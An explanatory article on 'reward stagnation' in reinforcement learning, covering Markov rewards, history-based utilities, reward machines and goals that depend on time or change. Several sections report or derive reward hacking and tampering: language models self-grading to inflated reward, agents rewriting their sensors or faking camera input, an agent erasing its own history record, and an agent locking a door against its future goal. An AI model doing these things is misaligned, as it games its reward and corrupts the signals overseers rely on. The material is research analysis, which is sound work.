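# Time-dependent utility functions and history-based objectives as a response to reward stagnation

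## Why an agent with a fixed reward settles into one state

An artificial agent that maximises a fixed reward finds the best situation it can reach, or the best cycle of situations, and stays there for good. "Reward stagnation" is a descriptive label for this tendency, not an established technical term. Time-dependent utility functions and history-based objectives are proposed remedies, for use when a score for the agent's present situation does not capture what its designers want. A utility function gives each outcome a number. A time-dependent one gives the same situation different numbers at different times, and a history-based objective makes the number depend on earlier events as well as present ones.

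### Agents, rewards and returns

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, improves its decisions by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is the environment. At each step the agent is in some state, which describes its situation at that moment. It picks an action, moves to the next state and receives a number called the reward. The history is the sequence of states and actions so far, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions.

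The quantity the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no end, and it gives more weight to rewards that come sooner (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). For example, a reward of 5 on every step forever has a discounted sum of 5/(1 − γ), which is 50 when γ = 0.9. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 1, the agent may have no reason to hurry. Murphy gives the example of a row of cells with one goal that gives a reward of 1 on entry. When γ = 1, every first move in that row has the same value, because the agent can always reach the goal later.

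### Three rooms

Rooms A, B and C lie in a row and give rewards of 1, 3 and 5 for each time step the agent enters or stays in them. The agent starts in A, can stay put or move to a neighbouring room at each step, and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step. Four of its options compare as follows.

| Plan from A | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |
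| Go to B and stay | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 30 |
| Alternate between B and C | 3, 5, 3, 5, … | about 39.5 |
| Go to C and stay | 3, 5, 5, 5, … | 48 |

The last figure is 3 for passing through B plus 0.9 × 50 for staying in C forever. No plan earns more. Once in C, an agent that steps out to B and straight back collects 3 and 5 instead of 5 and 5, so it loses 2, measured from the moment it leaves, no matter which step it leaves on.

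The discount factor γ can change where the agent settles. If B gave no reward, going from A to C would mean giving up a reward of 1 now for rewards of 5 later, which is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.2. A more short-sighted agent would still settle, but it would stay in A forever and receive the lower reward.

### Why the past drops out

The rewards in the three rooms are Markov rewards, meaning they depend only on the current state and action, or on the latest transition. In a Markov decision process, the standard model built on such rewards, the probability of each next state also depends only on the current state and action.

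A policy in this model can depend on the entire history. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts with such policies, then narrows them to those that depend only on the present state and the date, and finally to stationary policies, which depend on the present state alone. The simplest policies are also deterministic, meaning they always pick the same action in the same state. The three-room world has infinitely many history-dependent policies but only twelve stationary deterministic ones (two choices in A, three in B, two in C). Searching those twelve is enough to find an optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) states that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, provided the rewards and transition rules stay the same over time.

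Suppose one run reached room B from A and another reached it from C. Both runs now have the same moves available, and those moves bring the same rewards. The rewards already collected differ, but the agent's later moves can't change them. So any continuation that is best for one run is also best for the other.

Bellman's equation puts this argument into a formula. Write V(s) for the best return available from state s. In a world without chance,

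V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. Neither the history nor the date appears on the right-hand side. For the three rooms the solution is V(A) = 48, V(B) = 50 and V(C) = 50. In C, staying is worth 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 50 and leaving for B is worth 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48, so the agent stays, however long it has been there.

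In a deterministic world with finitely many states, an agent must eventually return to a state it has already visited. If its policy is stationary and deterministic, it then acts as it did before and repeats the same cycle forever. The cycle may be a single state or a longer loop. For example, if an agent is rewarded for entering a room but not for staying there, the best policy may be to move back and forth between two rooms. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with a software demonstration of idealised agents, includes an environment with a longer loop, where waiting gives a reward of 1,000 once every six steps and the greedy alternative gives 4 at a time. An agent that knew the environment and planned at least six steps ahead found the six-step cycle, which is the optimal policy there. In a world with chance, the agent may keep visiting different states, but it still follows the same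 policy.

Under this result, an agent can ignore the past but does not have to. If B also had a reward of 5, the agent could move between B and C in any pattern without losing reward, but it would gain nothing by moving. Lowering every room's reward by the same amount would not keep the agent from settling, because adding a constant to all rewards leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, as Grand-Clément notes. An agent with rewards of −4, −2 and 0 goes to C and stays there, just like an agent with rewards of 1, 3 and 5.

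The argument depends on the Markov assumption and on the form of the objective. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) proves that stationary policies suffice under the Markov assumption, and notes that history-dependent policies may do better without it, as when the present observation leaves out something relevant. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents scored on their best result in k attempts instead of an expected sum. For these agents, policies that ignore history can fall short of the best policy by a constant factor.

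### Why exploration ends

So far the agent has known the reward in each room. A learning agent has to explore to discover these rewards, which takes time away from the best room it knows. One common method, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action with small probability ε (epsilon). If ε never changes, the agent keeps leaving C at random and loses 2 in reward on each short trip. Murphy points out that designers can avoid this loss by lowering ε to zero over time, which ends the random actions.

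An agent that reasons about its own uncertainty stops when looking costs more than it promises. Suppose the agent sits in B, earns 3 a step and has never seen C. It gives probability p to C's paying 5, and otherwise expects C to pay nothing; a single visit would settle the question. Staying in B is worth 30. A visit is worth 50 if C pays, and 27 if it does not, since the agent then walks back having missed one payment. The visit is worthwhile only if

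50p + 27(1 − p) > 30,

which means p above roughly 13 per cent. Below that, an agent that calculates perfectly stays in B for ever and never discovers its mistake.

The same thing happens to far more sophisticated agents. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in, favouring simpler ones. In some environments, its performance provably never converges to the optimum. Aslanides explains that at some point the expected payoff no longer seems to justify further exploration. Aslanides also simulated a related agent that began almost certain that the squares next to it were traps with a penalty of 5 per step for ever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was 1 per step. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run.

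Rewarding an agent for information does not reliably keep it moving. Aslanides tested three "knowledge-seeking" agents on a ten-by-ten grid where one tile gave out rewards at random. In one version, the position of that tile was the only unknown. Two of the agents valued improbable observations. Once they found the tile, it was the only source of unpredictability left, so they stayed on it indefinitely. They had explored about 66 per cent of the grid on average after 200 steps. The third agent valued reductions in its own uncertainty. Once it found the tile, it had nothing more to learn, so it valued every action equally and wandered at random.

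### What counts as reward stagnation

Reward stagnation occurs when an agent with a fixed reward settles permanently into the best state or loop it has found. This includes both the agent in C, which has found the true optimum, and the agent that never left B. Neither has malfunctioned, and each continues to earn as much reward as it can expect to get.

Settling into one state differs from a plateau in training, where learning stops producing better policies. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) traced one kind of plateau in PPO, a widely used training algorithm, to updates that were too large for the noise in the data. The policy kept jumping around a local optimum instead of settling. They fixed this by collecting experience from more copies of the environment at once. In a demanding physics simulation,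 standard configurations levelled off before ten billion interactions, while training with over a million parallel copies kept improving up to a trillion.

Other work on training uses these terms differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses "stagnation" only for agents that fail to maintain or improve their policies as training goes on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, distinguishes a "stalled" run, which has lost its learning signal, from a "saturated" one, which has used up the signal available. Saturation comes closest to reward stagnation, since in both cases little remains to gain. But reward stagnation describes an agent's behavior rather than its learning curve, so a better training algorithm would get the three-room agent into C sooner, and the agent would still stay there.

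Wireheading is also a separate problem. Africa and Ting (2025) define it as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of pursuing what the reward is meant to encourage. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting trained two language models under several arrangements, one of which used the grade each model gave itself as its reward. With self-grading, one model's reward on a summarisation task rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

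Wireheading is one form of tampering, which means interfering with the reward mechanism or the information it uses. A tampering agent may well settle into one state afterwards. In one of Aslanides's demonstrations, an agent stopped looking for the reward tile as soon as a tile that let it rewrite its own sensors came within planning range. After the rewrite, every action brought the maximum reward, and the agent never did anything useful again. The three-room agent, by contrast, has not tampered with anything, and its reward of 5 in C is real. Protecting the reward signal would stop the sensor-rewriting agent but would not change the three-room agent's behaviour.

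### When settling is a problem

Settling into one state is often not a problem. A thermostat that brings a room to 20 degrees and holds it there has done its job, and varying the temperature would serve no purpose. Much of control engineering aims at this kind of steadiness. If the designer wants to keep something in a good condition, and the reward measures that condition properly, an agent that settles is a success.

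Designers object to an agent staying in one state when the reward is a proxy for something the agent can't achieve by staying there. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, step away and touch it again, without trying to win. This is farming, which means repeating a cycle in the world because each round earns reward, without serving the designer's purpose. Other designers want continuing discovery. A machine built to find new materials is no longer useful if it keeps resubmitting its best early find, even if that find was real. People who count boredom among the human values worth preserving also object to repetition itself. A better reward for the present state may be enough to fix the football case. The other two are harder to fix that way because they depend on how the present relates to the past.

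The remedies therefore replace the fixed Markov reward. Designers can base the reward on the agent's history, so that a run through A, B and C may score higher than the same number of steps in C alone. They can make the reward depend on time, so that C is the best room this week and B is the best room next week. They can compare the present with earlier values, by rewarding improvement on past experience or by deducting something when the agent returns to a value it has already had. Or they can reduce the reward for repetition, so that C gives 5 on the first visit and a little less on each later visit, until the agent does better by walking to B.

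## Scoring a whole history instead of the present state

The agent in room C stays there because each step in C gives a reward of 5, however long the agent has been there. A designer who wants the agent to move on can instead use a utility function over histories, u(h), which assigns one number to each complete sequence of states and actions. Such a function can favour variety, for example, or a certain order of events.

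The discounted return is already a function of this kind:

u(h) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

A sum of per-step rewards is a special case of a utility over histories because what each step adds depends only on that step and its date. A utility could instead count each room only once, adding 1 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, without discounting. The history "C, B" is then worth 8, while "C, C" is worth only 5. A fixed reward for C can't reproduce these values, because C adds 5 on the first visit and 0 on the second.

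### When preferences over histories reduce to rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when preferences over histories reduce to a sum of Markov rewards. They start with an agent's preferences between histories, and between lotteries that produce different histories with known probabilities. They take four conditions on these preferences from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences never form a cycle (transitivity). Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which one the agent prefers (independence). If the agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y (continuity). An agent that meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function over histories.

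Any such utility yields a reward straight away. When step t follows history h, let the reward be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If each room counts only once, entering C earns 5 after "A, B" but 0 after "A, B, C, B". Bowling and colleagues point out that computing this reward generally requires remembering the whole run, so it is not a Markov reward.

Their fifth condition, Temporal γ-Indifference, is what makes the reward Markov. Take two histories, h₁ and h₂, and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in utility between them may then shrink, but it may not grow or change direction:

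u(t, h₁) − u(t, h₂) = γ(t) × [u(h₁) − u(h₂)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The factor γ(t) can depend on the step t but not on the histories. When it equals 1, an agent facing two equally likely histories does not care which of them the extra step delays, even if it likes one much better than the other. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

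for some reward r(t) that depends on the single step t. Applying this formula to one step after another gives a discounted sum of Markov rewards, in which the discount may differ from step to step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the condition to a single fixed discount factor.

The utility that counts each room once meets the first four conditions but violates the fifth. With no earlier visits, C is worth 5 and B is worth 3, a difference of 2 in C's favor. If a visit to C comes first, "C, C" is worth 5 and "C, B" is worth 8, a difference of 3 in B's favor. The factor γ(t) would have to be −1.5 to produce this change, but discounting can only weaken a preference, not reverse it.

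A remedy for stagnation needs this reversal. The designer wants an agent that prefers room C to room B until it has visited C, and prefers B afterwards. By Bowling and colleagues' theorem, no Markov reward on rooms can express this preference.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops a different condition, continuity, and keeps Temporal γ-Indifference. Each reward then becomes a list of numbers, and a later number matters only when two options tie on all the earlier ones. Each reward still depends on a single step, so the agent still has no use for its past.

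*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) finds a related limit by starting with a designer who divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses this division if every acceptable policy has a strictly higher return from the start than every unacceptable one (Abel and Ho, 2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*). For some tasks and environments, no Markov reward expresses the division.

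Suppose an agent passes two forks in a corridor and turns left or right at each. The branches rejoin between the forks, so the agent's state at the second fork is the same whichever way it turned at the first. The designer accepts left-left and right-right, and rejects the two mixed routes. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b at the first fork, and c and d at the second. The accepted routes then score a + c and b + d, and the rejected ones score a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the two accepted routes can't both score higher than the two rejected ones. The correct turn at the second fork depends on the first turn, and a reward based only on the present state and turn can't reflect that.

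### Objectives with different discount factors

An agent can need memory even when each of its objectives has a Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives 3.00 for working every day, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, and 3.18 for playing twice first, so the best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow.

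The next day the agent makes the same calculation, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is worth 1.00, the lowest of the four plans. To follow the best plan, it would have to remember that it had already played.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He requires the combined preferences, like the separate ones, to meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The combined preferences must also be consistent over time, so that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match the preferences held tomorrow. And if two options are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combination. Under mild technical conditions, these requirements can be met only if all the objectives have the same discount factor, which must also be the combined discount factor.

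Pitis's fix adds one parameter per objective to the state to track how far the weight on that objective has fallen. This is enough in the example. Valued from the first day, play on the second day is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so an agent that tracks these weights will play once and then work.

### A decision process with history-dependent rewards

Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give the formal model for agents of this kind. Like a Markov decision process, it has states, a starting state, actions and transition probabilities. Only the reward differs, since it depends on the whole sequence of states so far. The agent maximises the expected value of

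R(s₀) + γR(s₀, s₁) + γ²R(s₀, s₁, s₂) + …

The world itself is still Markov. Thiébaux and colleagues have in mind tasks such as a care robot making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, or visiting every room on a ward in a set order.

A reward for the present state can't express even the simplest of these tasks, which is to reward the first visit to a room and no later one. The histories "A, B, C" and "A, B, C, B, C" end in the same room after the same move from B. A Markov reward depends only on that room and that move, so it can't reward the first arrival at C without rewarding every return from B equally.

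Thiébaux and colleagues use an example with two states. In the starting state, one action reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. From the goal, the agent can stay or go back. Only the first arrival at the goal is rewarded. Adding one bit that records whether the agent has reached the goal before turns this into an ordinary Markov decision process with four states, one of which gives a reward. Any policy for the four-state process translates into a history-dependent policy for the original with the same expected return.

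### Adding a memory to the state

The same fix works for more complicated rules. If a designer wants to give the agent a one-time reward of 10 for visiting room A and then room B, the designer first lists the facts about the past that matter. Here, the agent has either not yet visited A, visited A but not yet B afterwards, or finished. The designer then writes down how each move changes the situation.

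| Memory | Agent enters A | Agent enters B | Agent enters another room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no visit to A yet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: A visited | 1 | 2, and pay 10 | 1 |
| 2: finished | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A table like this is a finite automaton, or a reward machine if it has rewards attached. The designer then pairs each room with each memory state, which gives nine pairs for three rooms, and uses the pairs as the states of a new decision process. The agent receives the reward of 10 when it enters room B from memory state 1. The reward for a move now depends only on the current pair and the next one, so ordinary methods apply.

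An agent that starts in C and walks C, B, A, B passes through memory states 0, 0, 1 and 2. It receives no reward the first time it enters B, when the pair of room and memory state is (B, 0), and a reward of 10 the second time, when the pair is (B, 2).

Some rules need more memory than others. In a building with 20 rooms, the rule "never the same room twice" requires a record of every room visited so far. Each room is either on the record or not, so there are up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible records. The agent's present room is always on the record, which leaves about 10.5 million possible pairs of room and record. A rule against going straight back to the previous room requires a record of only that room, so 20 memory states are enough.

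*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a test for how far a designer can compress a history. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, every possible continuation is equally good after both, and both conditions still hold after any further step. Haskell proves that, under certain assumptions about the preferences, merging histories this way gives the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation.

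In the 20-room building, two runs pass the test if both have obeyed the rule, visited the same rooms and ended in the same room, even if they visited the rooms in a different order, so the record can leave out the order. Runs that have visited different sets of rooms fail the test, because one has visited a room that the other hasn't. The million records therefore can't be reduced further unless the building's layout makes some of them impossible. That is still far fewer than the number of complete histories, since there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten rooms if every room opens onto every other.

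The result about settling applies again once a memory is added, because the pairs of room and memory form an ordinary Markov decision process. If the world is deterministic and there are finitely many pairs, an agent with a stationary deterministic policy over them still ends up repeating a fixed cycle.

Suppose C gives a reward of 5 on the first visit and nothing afterwards, while A and B still give 1 and 3. The best plan from A is to go through B to C, then return to B and stay there, so the agent still settles in one state. With γ = 0.9, this plan has a discounted return of 31.8, compared with 30 for going to B and staying there from the start.

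Under the rule "never the same room twice", the agent keeps moving until it has seen all 20 rooms, after which every step breaks the rule. A rule against revisiting rooms from the last five steps would keep it moving forever, but in a fixed loop of at least six rooms. This argument applies to any record except one that can grow without limit, such as an unbounded count of visits.

### Why the policy needs the memory too

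When the reward depends on the record, the agent also has to use that record to choose its actions. Suppose it starts in B, the middle room, and earns a reward for visiting A and then C. It should go left the first time it is in B and right the second time. A deterministic policy that depends only on the room picks the same direction both times. If that direction is left, the agent walks between A and B forever and never collects the reward.

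Random choice is a poor substitute for memory. An agent with one bit of memory finishes the task in three steps. An agent that instead tosses a fair coin whenever it is in B takes seven steps on average, and longer if the coin is biased.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in systems trained on human feedback. A person's rating of a text may depend on a mood that earlier passages created, so the best policy must account for those passages. Treating each whole history as a separate state would work in principle, but the theoretical difficulty of learning then grows exponentially with the length of the run. Under the paper's model, methods that use hidden states such as mood reduce this part of the difficulty to polynomial growth.

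One example is a combination lock that clicks only when every digit so far is correct. With ten wheels of ten digits, there are 10 billion combinations. If the agent can hear every click, it can try the digits one wheel at a time and needs at most 100 attempts. It has to remember which digits clicked, but it does not have to treat every sequence of attempts as a new situation.

### What recent algorithms achieve

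The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to treat each pair of state and memory as unrelated to the others. This is wasteful because the agent must relearn facts that don't depend on its memory. For example, a door that opens to the left does so whether or not the agent has been to room A.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) introduced QR-Max, an algorithm that learns how the world responds to actions separately from how the memory changes, so the agent can use what it learns about the world in one memory state in all the others.

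In a world with 100 cells, four actions and five memory states, a learner that treats every pair of cell and memory state as new has 2,000 combinations of cell, memory state and action to sample. At 39 samples each, the threshold Trapasso and colleagues used, it needs 78,000 samples. QR-Max samples 400 combinations of cell and action 39 times each and observes 500 memory updates once each, for a total of 16,100.

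Trapasso and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds with delivery tasks, such as collecting a letter, then a coffee, and taking both to an office. The table shows the average number of training steps, over ten runs, that each method needed to match the optimal policy. QR-Max builds on R-Max, an older algorithm, which was applied directly to the pairs in these tests. QRM is given the reward machine but does not build a model of the world. QR-MaxRM is a version of QR-Max that is also given the reward machine.

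| Grid | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM | R-Max | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| 12 × 9 | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15 × 15 | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

The largest grid had two coffee machines. Delivering coffee from the nearer one earned 1, and delivering coffee from the other earned 1,000. QRM kept going to the nearer machine for most of its nearly ten million steps, much like the agent that never left room B. Rewarding the right sequence of events does not by itself make an agent explore enough to find that sequence.

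QR-Max has to be given its memory. Trapasso and colleagues assume the agent always sees the current memory state and leave aside the harder case in which it does not. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) let the agent learn what to remember. One neural network updates a small memory after each observation, and another chooses an action from that memory. Training adjusts both networks to increase reward.

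Kar and colleagues compared their method with two others that train the memory to predict future observations. The five tasks included mazes in which different places look alike and a machine with hidden wear. Over ten runs of a million steps per task, with each run scored by its best checkpoint, their method had the highest median result on all five tasks. Its learning curves fluctuated more on some tasks. The proof shows convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes to the networks bring no first-order improvement, so the policy may still be far from the best one.

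### Who keeps the record

An agent trained in this way learns to remember whatever helps it earn reward. This is harmless in Kar and colleagues' experiments, because the environment computes the reward from what actually happened. Forgetting something can't change that reward, but it could if the reward depended on the agent's own memory.

The true history is the sequence of events that took place, and the stored history is a device's record of them. The formulas so far treat the two as identical, but in a real machine the stored history is a file or a set of memory cells that the agent may be able to alter. An agent that does so is tampering with the information used to compute its reward.

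Suppose the agent has already visited all three rooms and is now in C. Each room gives its usual reward, minus 4 if the room is on the record. Staying in C therefore gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other rooms give negative rewards. The agent can also erase the record, which takes one step and gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Plan | Return if the stored record counts | Return if the true history counts |
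|---|---|---|
| Stay in C | 1, 1, 1, 1, … = 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … = 10 |
| Erase the record, stay one step, repeat | 0, 5, 0, 5, … = about 23.7 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … = about 4.7 |

If the reward depends on the stored record, the agent more than doubles its return by erasing that record. It also never leaves C, so the penalty for repetition fails to prevent repetition and leads the agent to tamper with its record. This is a deduction from the definitions, not an experimental result, though an experiment with an agent that resets its own needs provides a parallel.

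A heavier penalty makes the problem worse. When the agent erases its record, it gives up one step's reward, which is 5 minus the penalty, and avoids the penalty on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the erasing plan beats staying put once the penalty exceeds about 2.6. Below that level the agent leaves its record alone, but it also loses less by repeating itself.

The obvious precaution is to keep the record where the agent can't reach it. This stops the agent from erasing entries, but not from causing false ones. If the log depends on a camera, an agent that covers the lens before entering C may leave no trace of the visit, even though the log accurately records what the camera saw.

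*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of interference with a reward's input. In its example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera and collect the reward without moving a real diamond.

A history-based reward is part of the solution here. A reward based only on the latest image is the same for a diamond and a picture of one, but a reward based on the whole sequence of actions and observations can also depend on whether the agent went to fetch the pictures. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, some history-based reward avoids the problem, since the reward can be given only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In their example, the agent is rewarded for moving one step up,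 one step right and then stopping.

They call this solution "perhaps impractical". A designer who could write down the right policy in such detail could program the agent to follow it directly. A utility function over histories is also flexible enough to fit any behaviour, which matters for arguments about power-seeking.

The solution also assumes that the reward function receives the full history. Everitt and colleagues note that history-based rewards do not in general stop an agent from replacing the reward function itself, because the original function can't penalise anything once it has been replaced. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can erase the record, since a reward based on the record can't penalise the erasure once the entry about it is also gone.

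### Utility over a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes defining utility over what the agent believes about the world instead of over its observations. The proposal responds to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. Ring and Orseau had argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward.

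Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first uses its actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment, q. It then works out what is likely to have happened in the world according to that model, and averages the utility over the possibilities:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible course of events inside the model, including events the agent did not observe.

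In one of Hibbard's examples, the world has three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can overwrite both sensor readings, but it would then miss the slips and guess less accurately. Hibbard proves that the agent does not overwrite the readings.

The same approach can remove the incentive to erase a record, because the objective depends on the past itself, which no action can change. Suppose the penalty applies whenever the agent has been in C before, according to its model of the world. An agent considering erasing its record knows that it has been in C and that this will still be true afterwards. It therefore expects the rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 and a return of 4.7 from erasing it, so it stays in C and collects 10.

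This works only if the agent judges the plan by its present beliefs. The reward at each later step could instead depend on what the agent believes at that step, based on the stored record. If, after erasing the record, it would think there was a 50 per cent chance that it had been in C, the expected penalty falls from 4 to 2. The erasing plan then gives rewards of 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, with a return of about 14.2, so erasing is worthwhile again. Erasing breaks even when the agent would put that chance at about 72 per cent. An agent that knew it could erase its record might be suspicious of an empty one, which would reduce the gain. Hibbard's formula avoids the difficulty by using the complete history h, which includes the act of erasing, but a machine with editable storage has only what remains of h after any edits.

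Everitt and colleagues draw a similar distinction for rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent has no incentive to influence its future predictive model if it plans as if its present one will stay in use, but it may have an incentive to keep the model as it is if it takes future changes into account. Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

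The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for one format would encourage the opposite behaviour under the other. Even with a stable format, an agent could look for beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

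Hibbard acknowledges further limits. He supports the approach with two examples and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model. A penalty for "returning to the same room" means little to an agent whose model does not divide the building into rooms. And if the world is deterministic, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe the world, so it loses the incentive to keep its sensors working.

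Basing utility on beliefs can't supply missing information either, because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a belief state contains no more than the history it summarises. If the agent's actions and observations don't show that the room it has entered is C, a utility computed from them can't count the visit as a return.

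## Goals that depend on the date and goals that change

A designer who wants variety without a record of past visits could make the goal depend on the date in one of two ways. A time-dependent utility function stays fixed but takes the date into account. A changing utility function is a series of different functions, each of which guides the agent only while it is in force. The two designs can produce the same moves, but they give the agent different reasons to interfere with its own future.

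### What a clock adds

Suppose an agent in the three-room world earns 5 for each odd day in room A, 5 for each even day in room B, and nothing otherwise. Starting in A on day 1, it alternates between the two rooms and earns 5 every day, the most it can get. It no longer stays in one room, but it repeats the same two-day loop forever.

If the schedule repeats every k days, the clock acts as a small memory that the agent's moves don't affect, so an agent with a fixed rule still ends up in a loop, as it would with any other finite memory. With n rooms, the loop lasts at most n × k days. A schedule that never repeats, such as "B on prime-numbered days and A on all others", would keep the agent out of a loop, but then the designer has written every change of room into the rule.

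Some schedules change the agent's goal every day without making it move. Suppose the agent earns 5 in A on odd days and 5 in C on even days. It can't alternate between them daily because they are two steps apart. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in A yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a return of about 26.3. Crossing to C and staying there yields about 24.2 because the agent misses a reward on the way, so it stays in A.

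### The same moves from a changing goal

Now suppose the agent has two functions instead of one. On odd days, its function gives 5 for every day spent in A, whatever the date. On even days, its function gives 5 for every day spent in B. It again moves A, B, A, B. But suppose that on day 1, while in A, it can lock the door permanently without penalty.

| Function used on day 1 | Keep alternating | Lock the door and stay in A |
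|---|---|---|
| One dated function: A on odd days, B on even days | 5, 5, 5, 5, … = 50 | 5, 0, 5, 0, … = about 26.3 |
| Odd-day function: A every day | 5, 0, 5, 0, … = about 26.3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, … = 50 |

The agent with a single date-dependent utility function leaves the door open, because its goal today includes moving to B tomorrow. The agent whose goal changes locks the door if it foresees the change and judges the future by today's function. It would give up about 23.7 units to do so.

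In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) pointed out that the importance someone gives to drinking champagne next September 26 may depend on the date itself, if it is their birthday, or on how far away the date is. The importance stays the same as the day approaches if only the date matters, but if distance matters, it may change, and the person's plans may change with it.

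### Paying today for a benefit every later day

The forum post *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* has "time-dependent" in its title but is about utility functions that change. The writer would give up 50 units of utility today to gain 1 unit on every later day, but worries that they may no longer value that gain tomorrow.

Suppose that each day there is a chance p that the goal changes and the benefit is lost for good. The chance that it survives n days is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected gain is

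(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + … = (1 − p)/p.

When p is 1 per cent, the gain is 99 and the trade is worthwhile. At 5 per cent, the gain is only 19, which is too small to justify the trade. The trade breaks even at p = 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If the benefit became a loss of 1 per day after the change, and the agent counted that loss, any positive p would make the trade bad, because the loss would continue forever.

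This calculation assumes that a change of goal destroys the benefit, as it would if the agent had to keep working for it. If the benefit arrives anyway, it is worth just as much by the standard of today's goal. Several commenters on the post argued that today's goal is the right standard, and that future goals matter only as far as the agent cares about them now. One pointed out that a person who expected to be rewired into a murderer tonight would warn someone rather than buy knives today to help their future self.

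The survival chance 1 − p works like a discount factor. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions a similar justification for ordinary discounting, in which the agent has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. A constant risk reduces the weight of future rewards at a constant rate, and an agent that discounts this way keeps to its plans, while other forms of discounting can make it abandon them.

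### Why preferences reverse

According to Lattimore and Hutter, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward d days away by 1/(1 + κd), can produce this preference reversal.

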